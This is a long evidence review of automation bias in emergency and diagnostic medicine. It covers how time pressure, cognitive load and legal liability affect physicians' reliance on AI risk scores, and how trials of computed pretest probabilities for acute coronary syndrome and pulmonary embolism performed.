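Holm and colleagues take their definition of automation bias from a systematic review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). Goddard and colleagues searched several research fields, with a focus on healthcare, and kept 74 of 13,821 papers. They list workload, task complexity and time constraint among the conditions that influence the bias, and explain all three as pressure on a person's limited mental resources. They also list experience with the task, experience with decision support, trust and confidence.

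A list of influences on reliance does not show how strong each one is, or whether it always has the same effect. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes the evidence on experience as conflicting. The evidence on time pressure also conflicts. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites one experiment in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less.

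Estimates of how often the bias occurs are more consistent. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the studies in Goddard's review found that clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Goddard later ran an experiment, described by Patient Safety Solutions, in which clinicians prescribed for 20 invented cases, saw simulated advice that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their prescriptions. They switched from right to wrong in 5.2% of cases, while the advice improved their decisions in 13.1%.

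A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality links cognitive overload to mistakes and to "default thinking" in place of conscious analysis. An overloaded physician may default to the AI tool's output, but may instead fall back on a personal routine, such as ordering a troponin test for everyone with chest pain. In that case, overload would reduce the tool's influence.

### Cognitive load in electronic prescribing

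Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera tested the overload explanation with medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated computer system. The system sometimes gave false safety alerts and sometimes failed to flag a dangerous prescription. The first report, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), compared simpler tasks with more complex ones, and some of the students were interrupted. The students showed automation bias, but neither complexity nor interruptions affected it.

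In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera measured students' cognitive load, the mental effort their work required. Students who made omission errors, letting through a dangerous prescription that the software had not flagged, had significantly lower load than the others, the opposite of what would be expected if overload caused automation bias. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), the same researchers also report that less checking was associated with more errors.

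These two results are consistent. Load depends on how a person does a task as well as on how hard the task is, and a student who looks up doses and interactions works harder than one who waits for an alert. Relying on the software may therefore have caused the low load, since students who left the checking to it had less to do. If so, the result does not show that quiet shifts make physicians careless or that busy shifts are harmless. An overloaded physician could still decide to stop checking, which would reduce the load they feel.

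Automation bias may not mainly affect people who are visibly struggling. A prescription with no alert is much like a patient labelled "low risk", because in both cases the software has given no reason to look further. A physician who sends such a patient home too early may have found the case easy. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that highly accurate automation is known to increase the bias, so a reliable tool on a quiet shift could carry as much risk of bias as a mediocre one on a busy shift.

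More checking would not catch every error, because people sometimes open the information that would expose the machine's mistake and still make the error. The same paper describes this as a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, which the attention theory of automation bias predicts. Interruptions had no effect on the students, but they might affect physicians in an emergency department, where real patients are waiting and interruptions are probably more disruptive.

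### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others. To create time pressure, a clock counted down from ten seconds for half of the images in each round.

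One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. They recorded automation bias when an expert gave a correct estimate alone but a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The table combines their results with those of *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment. Errors are in percentage points.

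| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. When this happened, the errors were about eight points larger under pressure. They conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

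Both parts of that conclusion are uncertain. Although the counts were identical, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction, so pressure could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it. The difference in severity is based on 19 cases in each condition, with errors that varied widely, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in severity from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger under pressure.

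The 7% figure is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right, so the chance of following the AI when it was wrong must have been higher. But pathologists vary a good deal on this task, and nobody made both estimates without AI, so some of the 38 answers that crossed the 25% line might have crossed it on a second look anyway. The AI also corrected 29 wrong judgements, and it reduced the average error more with the countdown (by 3.1 points) than without it (by 1.8), although that difference was not significant.

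The countdown most clearly affected how much weight the experts gave the AI. A separate measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), a statistically significant increase. Relying more on the AI under pressure may have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates got worse when they had only ten seconds, while the AI's did not change. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a rule of thumb that a person should move about halfway towards good independent advice, and the experts came closer to doing so under pressure. An emergency physician who has examined a patient for two minutes may likewise have good reason to give a risk score more weight than a colleague who took twenty minutes would.

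That argument does not extend to a symptom that nobody entered, since haste makes the software no better at taking account of it.

The distinction between frequency and severity also matters less for a decision to discharge than for a tumour estimate. A physician whose estimate falls below the testing threshold sends the patient home, whether it is slightly or far below. The number of estimates that cross the threshold because physicians give the AI more weight therefore matters more than how far they cross it. In the pathology experiment, the number of correct answers that became incorrect did not rise.

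*Stuck on Suggestions* also found that reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by 0.18 from under five years to over 15, although only two participants were in the lowest band. Experts relied on the AI slightly less if they were more confident when working alone, but more if they were more confident after seeing its estimate. Agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, so a physician's certainty after reading "low risk" is weak evidence that the label is right.

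Rosbach and colleagues point out that real deadlines come from the volume of work, not from a countdown on each case. None of these experiments tested physicians who were tired, as they might be on a night shift.

### The tool that physicians stopped opening

The most relevant evidence from a working emergency department is an evaluation of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several LLMs and used at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. The evaluation appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system.

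Physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study period, although expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers detected no adverse events. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a physician would open the system fell by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

If the odds kept falling by 28% every hour, a physician with a 60% chance of opening the system for a patient at the start of a shift (an invented figure) would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

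The figures do not establish Yesil's claim that shift fatigue directly caused the decline. Hours on shift measure fatigue only roughly, because the department may also fill up as the shift goes on, and a physician may have more unfinished cases to follow. Fatigue within a shift also poorly explains a fall over four weeks, because physicians rest between shifts. The system's novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which patients it could help with. They did use it selectively, with the odds of use about three times as high for radiology consultations.

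SHAKED had no clear effect on patient flow. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, which was not a statistically significant difference. The developers claim much larger effects in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), where they credit the system with cutting the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The evaluation is more informative than the developers' figures because it had a comparison unit, but it was not a randomised trial. The hospital's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), describes an observational study of two emergency wings.

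The decline in use may be consistent with the claim that tired physicians rely on machines, because the wish to save effort could make them ignore an optional tool and defer to an automatic one. SHAKED was optional and took effort to open, so a physician could save effort late in a shift by leaving it closed. When a risk score appears automatically in the patient's record, the physician has already seen it, and accepting it is easier than questioning it. Questioning the score means going back to the patient, finding the missing symptom and perhaps justifying another test.

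*Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* supports the view that the extra step matters. It describes a survey of 25 emergency department staff after four months with another tool, which predicted admissions. About half rarely used it and 17% never did. One of the main barriers was having to open it separately from the patient record at the start of each shift. The survey was very small, and staff used the tool mostly for logistics, so it shows only that people neglect software that is inconvenient to open.

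The SHAKED figures also do not show what physicians did with the advice after opening it. A physician who consults the system for one patient in ten may still follow its advice blindly for that patient. Only one of the 100 sampled outputs was judged inappropriate, so there would have been few chances to observe anyone following bad advice.

To test whether physicians rely more on an AI risk score later in a shift, researchers could display the score automatically on some shifts and hide it on others. They would then compare, hour by hour, how often physicians order tests for patients who have a low score and a worrying sign that the score leaves out. Physicians may order fewer tests late in a shift anyway, so a steeper decline on shifts when the score is visible would be evidence of greater reliance.

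### What mock juries blame physicians for

Fear of a lawsuit could also change how physicians respond to AI. Holm and colleagues note that, under ordinary negligence principles, the junior doctor in their example would be negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. They argue that this is often unfair, because the department told her to use the program and trust it.

Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with false labels, and his colleagues have tested how ordinary people assign blame. Their study appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 participants acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. The radiologist had made the same mistake in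 every version of a case, but the participants received different information about AI. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Share siding with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, and its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer that the radiologist missed, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

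Overruling an AI alarm seriously damaged the radiologist's defence. Agreement from the AI helped the defence much less than an overruled alarm hurt it. The difference between 56% and 50% could be chance, since each of the five versions of the brain bleed case had at most about 260 jurors.

The error rate disclosed in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Participants who heard it were considerably more lenient. Disclosing an error rate also reduced the blame when the AI had flagged the abnormality. Bernstein's explanation is that people assume AI is perfect and, once they learn otherwise, become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. That explanation makes sense when the radiologist overruled an alarm, but in the third row the radiologist and the AI agreed. Perhaps a low false omission rate made their shared mistake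 look like rare bad luck, or made trusting the result seem reasonable.

Radiologists may overrule alarms fairly often. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading of a scan, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. However, the trust people report may not match what they do, since readers in experiments often followed labels that contradicted what they would have seen alone.

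In a later experiment, Bernstein and his colleagues varied how the radiologist had worked. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the case of a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain CT. The 282 participants, acting as jurors, all learned that the radiologist had missed a bleed that the AI flagged. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, and others that the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it (AJMC, 2026). Jurors sided with the patient more often after the single reading, a difference of almost 50% according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). The radiologist's conclusion and the harm were the same in both versions, so the jurors were crediting the radiologist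 for evidence of independent judgement.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports an experiment with 2,000 US adults, in which participants judged physicians less liable when they had accepted the AI's advice, and also when they had provided standard care. The experiment concerned treatment decisions in precision medicine, which tailors care to the individual patient.

All of these jurors were members of the public responding to invented cases. Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist yet for how AI changes malpractice liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts decide liability instead of lay jurors in some legal systems.

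### Legal risk after a reassuring output

None of the juries judged an emergency physician who sent a patient home after a reassuring AI output, so any conclusion about that situation is an inference. The closest comparison is the version in which the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed. If real jurors reasoned the same way, a reassuring output would slightly protect a physician who missed a disease, and would protect them substantially if the jury also heard that such outputs are rarely wrong.

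Ordering a test despite a reassuring AI output would usually carry less legal risk than discharging the patient. If the test is negative, there is no missed diagnosis to sue over, though the test itself could still harm the patient. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore make physicians more likely to test, with or without AI. Bernstein expects AI alarms to strengthen this effect and lead to more "defensive medicine", tests that physicians order mainly to protect themselves. A reassuring output could weaken the effect, because a physician who would have ordered a D-dimer test partly for legal protection may feel that a recorded 1% risk of pulmonary embolism is protection enough.

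Relying on the AI's estimate for legal protection may spare the patient a needless test when the estimate is sound, but it may protect the physician very little when the estimate leaves out something important. In the mock trials, the radiologist and the AI had examined the same scan, so the AI's mistake suggested that the bleed was hard to see. But a physician who knows that a breathless patient fainted on the stairs has information that the program never received, and the patient's lawyer would surely point that out. Following the AI's advice might also conflict with standard care. If a department normally repeats the troponin test and the software suggests discharge after the first, the physician cannot follow both, and the experiment with 2,000 adults suggests that departing from either could increase the blame.

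It is less clear whether any of this changes what physicians do, because the mock trials measured only jurors' reactions. Radiologists in Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment raised fewer false alarms when they expected no record of the AI's result, but they did not miss significantly fewer cancers. This gives some reason to think that legal worry makes physicians follow an AI when it flags a problem, but much less reason to think that it makes them follow the AI when it finds none.

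## Patient trials in which physicians were shown a computed probability

Studies that use written cases or mock lawsuits involve no real patients, so they cannot measure the harm from needless scans or missed disease. In a few trials, emergency physicians treated real patients and saw a computed probability of disease for some but not others. Researchers compared what the physicians did in each group and, less thoroughly, what they missed. These trials are the strongest evidence that showing physicians a low probability can spare patients tests or hospital stays without obvious harm. They are much weaker evidence about missed disease, mainly because so few of the patients had the disease in question.

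### A probability printed on the ECG

*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports a trial with 10,689 patients at ten US emergency departments. The ACI-TIPI is an equation, developed by Selker and colleagues, that computes the chance that a patient's symptoms come from a sudden shortage of blood to the heart. This probability appeared automatically on some patients' ECGs but not on others'. Physicians then admitted each patient to a coronary care unit (CCU), a telemetry unit (where staff monitor the heart continuously), or an ordinary ward, or sent the patient home.

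The effect depended on the patient's condition, the physician's supervision and the hospital's supply of beds. The table gives the share of patients who went home.

| Patients | Setting | Without the number | With the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ischemia | Hospitals with many CCU beds and few telemetry beds | 49% | 52% |
| No ischemia | Residents working unsupervised, all hospitals | 45% | 56% |
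| Stable angina | Hospitals with many CCU beds | 20% | 22% |
| Stable angina | Hospitals with many telemetry beds | 10% | 21% |

Among patients with a heart attack or unstable angina (a threatened heart attack), 96% went to a coronary care unit (CCU) or telemetry unit whether or not the physician saw the computed probability. Stable angina is predictable chest pain from narrowed arteries. It is also a form of ischemia, but patients who have it do not always need a hospital bed, so sending more of them home was not necessarily a mistake. In hospitals with many CCU beds, the main effect of showing the probability was to reduce CCU admissions among patients with stable angina from 26% to 13%.

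Physicians who were shown the ACI-TIPI probability sent home more of the healthy patients and still admitted nearly all the patients who most needed admission. Selker and colleagues estimated that wide use of ACI-TIPI could prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary hospital stays a year in the United States.

However, the safety data are not strongest for unsupervised residents, whose decisions changed most. They sent home many more patients without ischemia when they saw the probability, but the 96% figure comes from a comparison by type of hospital rather than by type of physician. Residents might also have sent home a few more patients with heart attacks without much effect on the overall figure.

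ACI-TIPI also seldom produced very reassuring numbers. In Kline and colleagues' 2005 comparison, this older equation rarely put a patient below the 2% testing threshold, and only 7.1% of the patients it placed between 10% and 30% had acute coronary syndrome (ACS). Some of that gap probably reflects different definitions of disease, but an equation that tends to err on the high side is unlikely to give much false reassurance. Its safety record therefore cannot be assumed to apply to a program that shows physicians a probability below 2% for a quarter of their patients.

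### Four hundred patients with chest pain

*Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients* (Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2009) tested whether showing physicians a computed pretest probability would safely reduce testing. Kline's program estimates that probability by comparing each patient with earlier patients who match on eight inputs, a method called attribute matching.

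According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form*, an appraisal of the trial, the 400 patients came to Carolinas Medical Center in Charlotte, North Carolina, between 2005 and 2007. Each patient's physician had ordered a troponin test but had no definite plan to admit the patient. The computer's reading of the ECG also had to contain neither "ischemia" nor "infarction", so one machine helped select the patients before another computed a probability.

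A research coordinator collected the eight inputs. Immediately after taking the history and examining the patient, the physician estimated the chance of ACS within 45 days, usually before seeing any laboratory results. The coordinator then opened a sealed envelope with the patient's random assignment. In one group, both physician and patient received a printout showing the computed probability as a percentage and as a picture made of icons. In the other group, nobody computed the probability until more than 45 days later. Physicians and patients in both groups could choose any tests they wanted.

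The researchers excluded 31 people who had used cocaine or left before their care was complete, then compared the following outcomes. The radiation threshold in the table is 5 millisieverts (mSv). Lifetime cancer risk is thought to rise significantly above that dose, according to MDedge's *Pretest Predicted ACS in Low-Risk Patients*.

| | No printout (185 patients) | Printout (184 patients) |
|---|---|---|
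| Missed or delayed diagnosis of ACS | 1 | 0 |
| Chest imaging above 5 mSv with a negative result | 20% | 9% |
| Admission without a significant cardiovascular diagnosis | 11% | 5% |
| Readmission within seven days | 11% | 4% |
| "Very satisfied" with the explanation | 38% | 49% |

The differences in imaging, readmission and satisfaction were statistically significant, and the difference in admissions was just short of significance. The one missed case was a patient without a printout who had unstable angina and received a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) 21 days after enrolment.

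The imaging results are especially favourable to the program. Physicians with the printout ordered fewer high-radiation scans (31 compared with 47), but more of their scans were positive (15 compared with 11), so the share with a positive result rose from 23% to 48%. If the printout had simply made physicians less inclined to investigate, positive scans should have fallen along with negative ones. The counts are small, but they are consistent with physicians ordering scans more selectively.

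The trial gives less support to the idea that the printout reduced the overall workup. Physicians who had the printout ordered 129 stress tests, which make the heart work harder to reveal poor blood flow, compared with 124 for those without it. Washington University in St. Louis points out that physicians had switched to tests without radiation, and found no clear reason why a probability of ACS would cause this. The trial also compared several outcomes, which raises the risk that one differed by chance.

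The program may not have given physicians any new information. Their own estimates of the probability of ACS averaged 4%, as did the program's. Both averages were too high, since only eight of the 369 patients (2.2%) had ACS. The estimates could still have differed widely for individual patients, but for many the printout probably confirmed what the physician already believed. It may have changed decisions without physicians trusting it over their own judgement, by giving them a document to support a choice or by helping patients accept one.

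### Two diseases, with advice about what to do

The next trial also gave physicians a probability of pulmonary embolism (PE) and suggested what to do in response to each probability. Kline led it at four US hospitals and reported it in *Multicenter, randomized trial of quantitative pretest probability to reduce unnecessary medical radiation* (2014). The 550 patients had both chest pain and shortness of breath, a nondiagnostic ECG, and no obvious diagnosis.

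For each patient, the physician supplied the information that a web program needed to estimate the chances of ACS and PE, 17 inputs in all according to Cardiovascular Business. Physicians in the intervention group then saw both probabilities and the program's advice, while the others received nothing. The trial's registry entry, Wake Forest University Health Sciences' *Assessment of Acute Disease to Reduce Imaging Costs (QUAADRICs)*, gives the rules behind the advice:

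| Computed probability | Advice for ACS |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | No further testing, if clinical suspicion is low and follow-up is available |
| 2.5% to 5.5% | Two troponin tests, 120 minutes apart, and no further testing if both are normal |
| Above 5.5% | A stress test |

| Computed probability | Advice for PE |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | No further testing, if clinical suspicion is low and follow-up is available |
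| 2.5% to 10% | A D-dimer blood test, and no further testing if it is normal |
| 10% to 20% | Immediate imaging of the lung arteries |
| Above 20% | Consider starting heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, before the diagnosis is certain |

If a physician is worried because a patient fainted, the program does not advise stopping, even if the patient's computed PE risk is 1%. The trial therefore tested a computed risk together with an instruction to keep using clinical judgement, rather than a "low risk" label alone.

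Over 90 days, the share of patients who received more than 5 mSv of radiation to the chest but had no significant heart or lung diagnosis fell from 33% to 25%, so about one patient in 12 avoided a substantial dose that would have had no benefit. The median cost of care fell from $1,275 to $934. Adverse events occurred in 16% of the control group and 11% of the intervention group, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.06).

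Two trials have found less high-radiation imaging of patients who turned out to be well, and neither found a sign of harm. The second trial makes it less likely that the first one's imaging result was due to chance. But the second trial does not separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of the advice, so physicians might have responded just as much to the advice alone.

*Outcomes and Radiation Exposure of Emergency Department Patients With Chest Pain* (2014), from the same project, examined whether physicians should trust a very low estimate. Of 840 patients with complete data, 227 had a computed risk below 2.5% for both ACS and PE. None of them had either within 90 days, but 26 had received more than 5 mSv of radiation and had no significant heart or lung disease. For these patients, relying on the estimate would probably have been better.

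In the same study, seven of the 227 patients had another significant heart or lung condition, which an estimate for ACS and PE does not directly address. None of the 227 had ACS or PE, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 1.7%, and its upper limit matches the rate of ACS that Kline and colleagues found in 2005 among patients with an estimated probability below 2%. The absence of cases may be partly due to luck or to the exclusion of anyone with an obvious diagnosis.

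The project also gives a reason to think physicians need the computed probability. Kline and Stubblefield (2013), in *Clinician Gestalt Estimate of Pretest Probability for Acute Coronary Syndrome*, compared physicians' own impressions with the computed estimates. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the research, said in its summary that physicians routinely overestimated the probability of both diseases, relative to the computer. A physician who starts too high and moves towards an accurate low number is correcting an error, but an observer who saw only the cancelled scan could mistake this for automation bias.

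### How many missed cases the trials could have overlooked

No physician who saw the printout in the 2009 trial missed a case of ACS. If the true chance of a miss is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the same upper limit as for the "normal" ECGs, about 3 divided by *n* (the rule of three), which is 1.6% for 184 patients.

The upper limit of 1.6% offers little reassurance, even though it is below the testing threshold of 2%, because only five of the 184 patients (2.7%) had ACS and physicians could not have missed it in the others. For a group of five, the rule of three is too rough, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45%. The trial is therefore compatible with physicians missing anywhere from none to nearly half of ACS cases.

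Even if physicians with the printout had missed all five cases, compared with the one miss in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant (P = 0.12 on Fisher's exact test). The published interval for the difference in misses has an upper limit of 15.0%, but a standard calculation from one miss in 185 and none in 184 gives about 3%, so the published figure may be a mistake.

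The summary of the 2014 trial gives total adverse events but no separate count of missed ACS or PE, and the registry entry does not list missed disease as an outcome. The calculation for that trial can therefore only give a best case, in which no cases were missed. The table assumes that the intervention group had about 270 patients and that about 12 of them had ACS or PE, the same proportion as among the 840 patients.

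| Patients whose physicians saw the number | Number | Missed | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 trial, all patients | 184 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 2009 trial, patients with ACS | 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 2014 trial, all patients | about 270 | 0 (assumed) | 1.1% |
| 2014 trial, patients with ACS or PE | about 12 | 0 (assumed) | 22% |

If any physician in the intervention group missed a case, the limits for the 2014 trial would be higher. The fall in total adverse events doesn't rule out a small increase in missed disease, because a drop in complications from tests could outweigh it.

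ACI-TIPI's trial was much larger, but the rule of three does not apply because it requires a count of zero misses, and this trial compared the shares of patients admitted. If 15.8% of its patients had a heart attack or unstable angina, the same as the share with ACS in Kline's reference database, each half of the trial would have had roughly 840 such patients. The 95% margin of error on the difference in their admissions would then be about two percentage points, so the share sent somewhere other than a CCU or telemetry unit could have risen from 4% to nearly 6% without being reliably detected.

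This effect is probably much smaller than any of these limits. Suppose 2% of patients have ACS, a tenth of those have a worrying sign that the program does not use, and physicians who see a low probability wrongly dismiss the sign half the time (all invented figures). Showing the probability would then cause one extra missed case per 1,000 patients. If physicians who were not shown it missed ACS in 0.5% of all patients, a trial would need about 86,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. None of these trials was close to that size.

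An extra miss per 1,000 patients might be acceptable if the program spared enough of the other 999 a harmful test. *Cost-effectiveness of quantitative pretest probability intended to reduce unnecessary medical radiation exposure* (2015) estimated such effects over a lifetime, using the 2014 trial for the short term and published data for later years. For 40-year-olds, the model predicted savings of about $500 a patient, fewer deaths from cancer, and a gain equivalent to two days of healthy life for women and six for men. It also predicted fewer deaths from ACS at age 40 but more at age 60. Simulated deaths do not show that the program harmed anyone, but the difference between ages is a reason not to assume that one cutoff suits all patients.

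### Favourable conditions

The 2009 trial protected physicians from some of the errors that a computed probability might cause. They had already examined the patient when the printout arrived, so they could not have skipped the examination because of it. They had also committed to an estimate of their own, which should have made them less likely to anchor on the program's number. A hospital that shows the number on the screen before the physician meets the patient removes both protections. Physicians in the trial may also have been more careful because a coordinator watched where each patient went.

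Both Kline trials excluded patients who may be less likely to return when their pain gets worse, and whom a wrong discharge could therefore harm more. The 2009 trial excluded people whom the researchers did not expect to reach afterwards, and the 2014 trial excluded homeless people and those in custody. In 2009, the researchers looked for missed disease by telephoning patients and checking one medical centre's records, so they could have overlooked a diagnosis made elsewhere that the patient did not report accurately.

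Less testing can make a program appear safer. If a physician orders no scan and a small clot dissolves without causing trouble, nobody will count it as missed. Missing it may benefit the patient, since treating a harmless clot carries a risk of bleeding. But because such clots go uncounted, equal numbers of later diagnoses do not prove that physicians detected equal amounts of disease.

The program's estimate was also uncertain, which a single percentage does not show. The 0.9% risk for the 41-year-old woman in Kline's 2005 example was based on only four cases of ACS, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, and the true risk for patients like her could be above or below the 2% threshold. About 13% of patients in that study had fewer than 50 matches, and Kline and colleagues set them aside as indeterminate. ACS was common among them, at 13.1%. A physician who sees "0%" needs to know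 how many earlier patients it is based on, because finding no cases among ten patients is much weaker evidence of low risk than finding none among 400.

The people who tested these tools had often helped create them. One co-author of the 2005 study wrote the matching program's code and worked for BreathQuant Medical Systems. Washington University in St. Louis describes attribute matching as proprietary. NEJM Journal Watch reports that an investigator on the 840-patient study owned stock in the company that makes the software. The 2009 investigators reported no relevant conflicts, according to MDedge. Kline told the same outlet that the result needed independent validation in a larger, different group of patients. The 2014 trial was larger and included three more hospitals, but Kline also led it.

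### RAPIDx AI and HeartSpot

RAPIDx AI was large enough to provide more evidence about safety, although its tool had a different purpose. Researchers randomly assigned 12 emergency departments in South Australia, six urban and six rural, to use the tool or to continue as usual. *Re-engineering the clinical approach to suspected cardiac chest pain assessment* (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, and the team presented the results at a congress in London in September 2024. The researchers had developed the tool's machine learning models themselves.

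High-sensitivity troponin tests detect very small amounts of heart damage, which can come from kidney disease, infection or hard exercise as well as from a heart attack. The tool estimated how likely each explanation was, including a type 1 heart attack, which begins when a fatty deposit in an artery ruptures. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment*, the tool also gave a prognosis and recommended treatment.

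The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected cardiac cause, whose average age was about 75. The tool did not improve outcomes. Within six months, 26.0% of patients in hospitals with the tool and 26.4% of those in the other hospitals had died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack, or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a cardiovascular problem. Medicom's *RAPIDxAI* also reports an exploratory analysis that left out 165 patients with an obvious type of heart attack on the ECG. It found fewer cardiovascular deaths or heart attacks with the tool, but the result only just reached significance and needs confirmation.

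These patients already had an abnormal blood test, so the main result is weak evidence about whether a low risk score makes physicians stop looking. The closest thing to a reassuring output was a classification other than type 1 heart attack. Among patients with that classification, 5.2% in the hospitals with the tool had coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries using a thin tube), compared with 9.4% in the other hospitals. Physicians apparently responded to the reassurance, but the summary results do not show whether any of the patients who avoided angiography needed it.

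The safety analysis covered a wider group, all patients whom the emergency department discharged directly. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reports that 40 of 4,664 such patients (0.86%) in hospitals with the tool died or had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 48 of 4,350 (1.1%) in the others. A simple calculation puts the difference between 0.65 percentage points lower and 0.16 points higher with the tool. That would rule out a large increase in harm, but the calculation does not account for the researchers having randomised only 12 hospitals, and an interval that did could be wider.

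At least 5,985 of the 9,014 discharged patients were not in the main analysis. Many presumably had normal troponin, so a tool for explaining raised troponin may have had little influence on their care. The good result could mean that physicians used the tool safely when deciding whom to discharge, or that they hardly used it then.

HeartSpot, a planned randomised trial described by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, should provide a more direct test. It will evaluate an AI model meant to improve testing for acute coronary syndrome in emergency departments. The researchers intend to build the model into routine care and measure both physicians' decisions and patients' health. They appear not to have published any results yet.

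### Whether physicians discounted a sign

These trials recorded tests, admissions and diagnoses, but none measured whether a physician discounted a particular symptom or sign. The recorded outcomes can all improve on average even if a few patients with an unusual warning sign go home too soon.

Kline's 2009 trial nevertheless collected some of the data needed to detect automation bias. Suppose a physician puts a patient's chance of acute coronary syndrome at 10% because the patient looks grey, but the program, which has no input for pallor, gives 1%. Researchers could compare the tests ordered for such patients with those ordered for patients who had the same two estimates but whose physicians saw no printout, the program's estimate having been calculated later. If physicians who saw the printout tested far fewer of these patients, they had let the program's number override their own judgement.

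To find out whether it had done so wrongly, the researchers would also need a record of why the physician was worried and enough follow-up to learn how many of these patients had ACS. With estimates averaging 4% and only 369 patients, there were probably too few large disagreements for a firm answer. The 840-patient project also recorded physicians' estimates and might give a firmer one, but Wake Forest University Health Sciences says there is no plan to share the individual patient data from the project's randomised trial.

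## Records of emergency care and reports of missed diagnoses

The trials of computed probabilities included too few patients with serious disease to show whether a low probability leads physicians to miss it. Hospital records cover many more patients, including some whom trials exclude. But the physicians who saw a reassuring output were not chosen at random, so their patients may have differed from the others from the start.

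### A diagnosis in the triage note

The most informative study of emergency care records, *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), did not involve AI. It analysed 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018 by patients with congestive heart failure who arrived short of breath. In this condition, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can collect in the lungs. Worsening heart failure was the obvious explanation for the shortness of breath, but a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) can cause the same symptom.

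Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse entered a short reason for the visit, based on the patient's own account. In 4,392 visits (4.1%), the nurse mentioned heart failure, for example by writing "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure) instead of just "SOB". All the patients already had a heart failure diagnosis on record. The table gives the results adjusted for measured differences between the patients.

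| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for PE | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time to PE test, if tested | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
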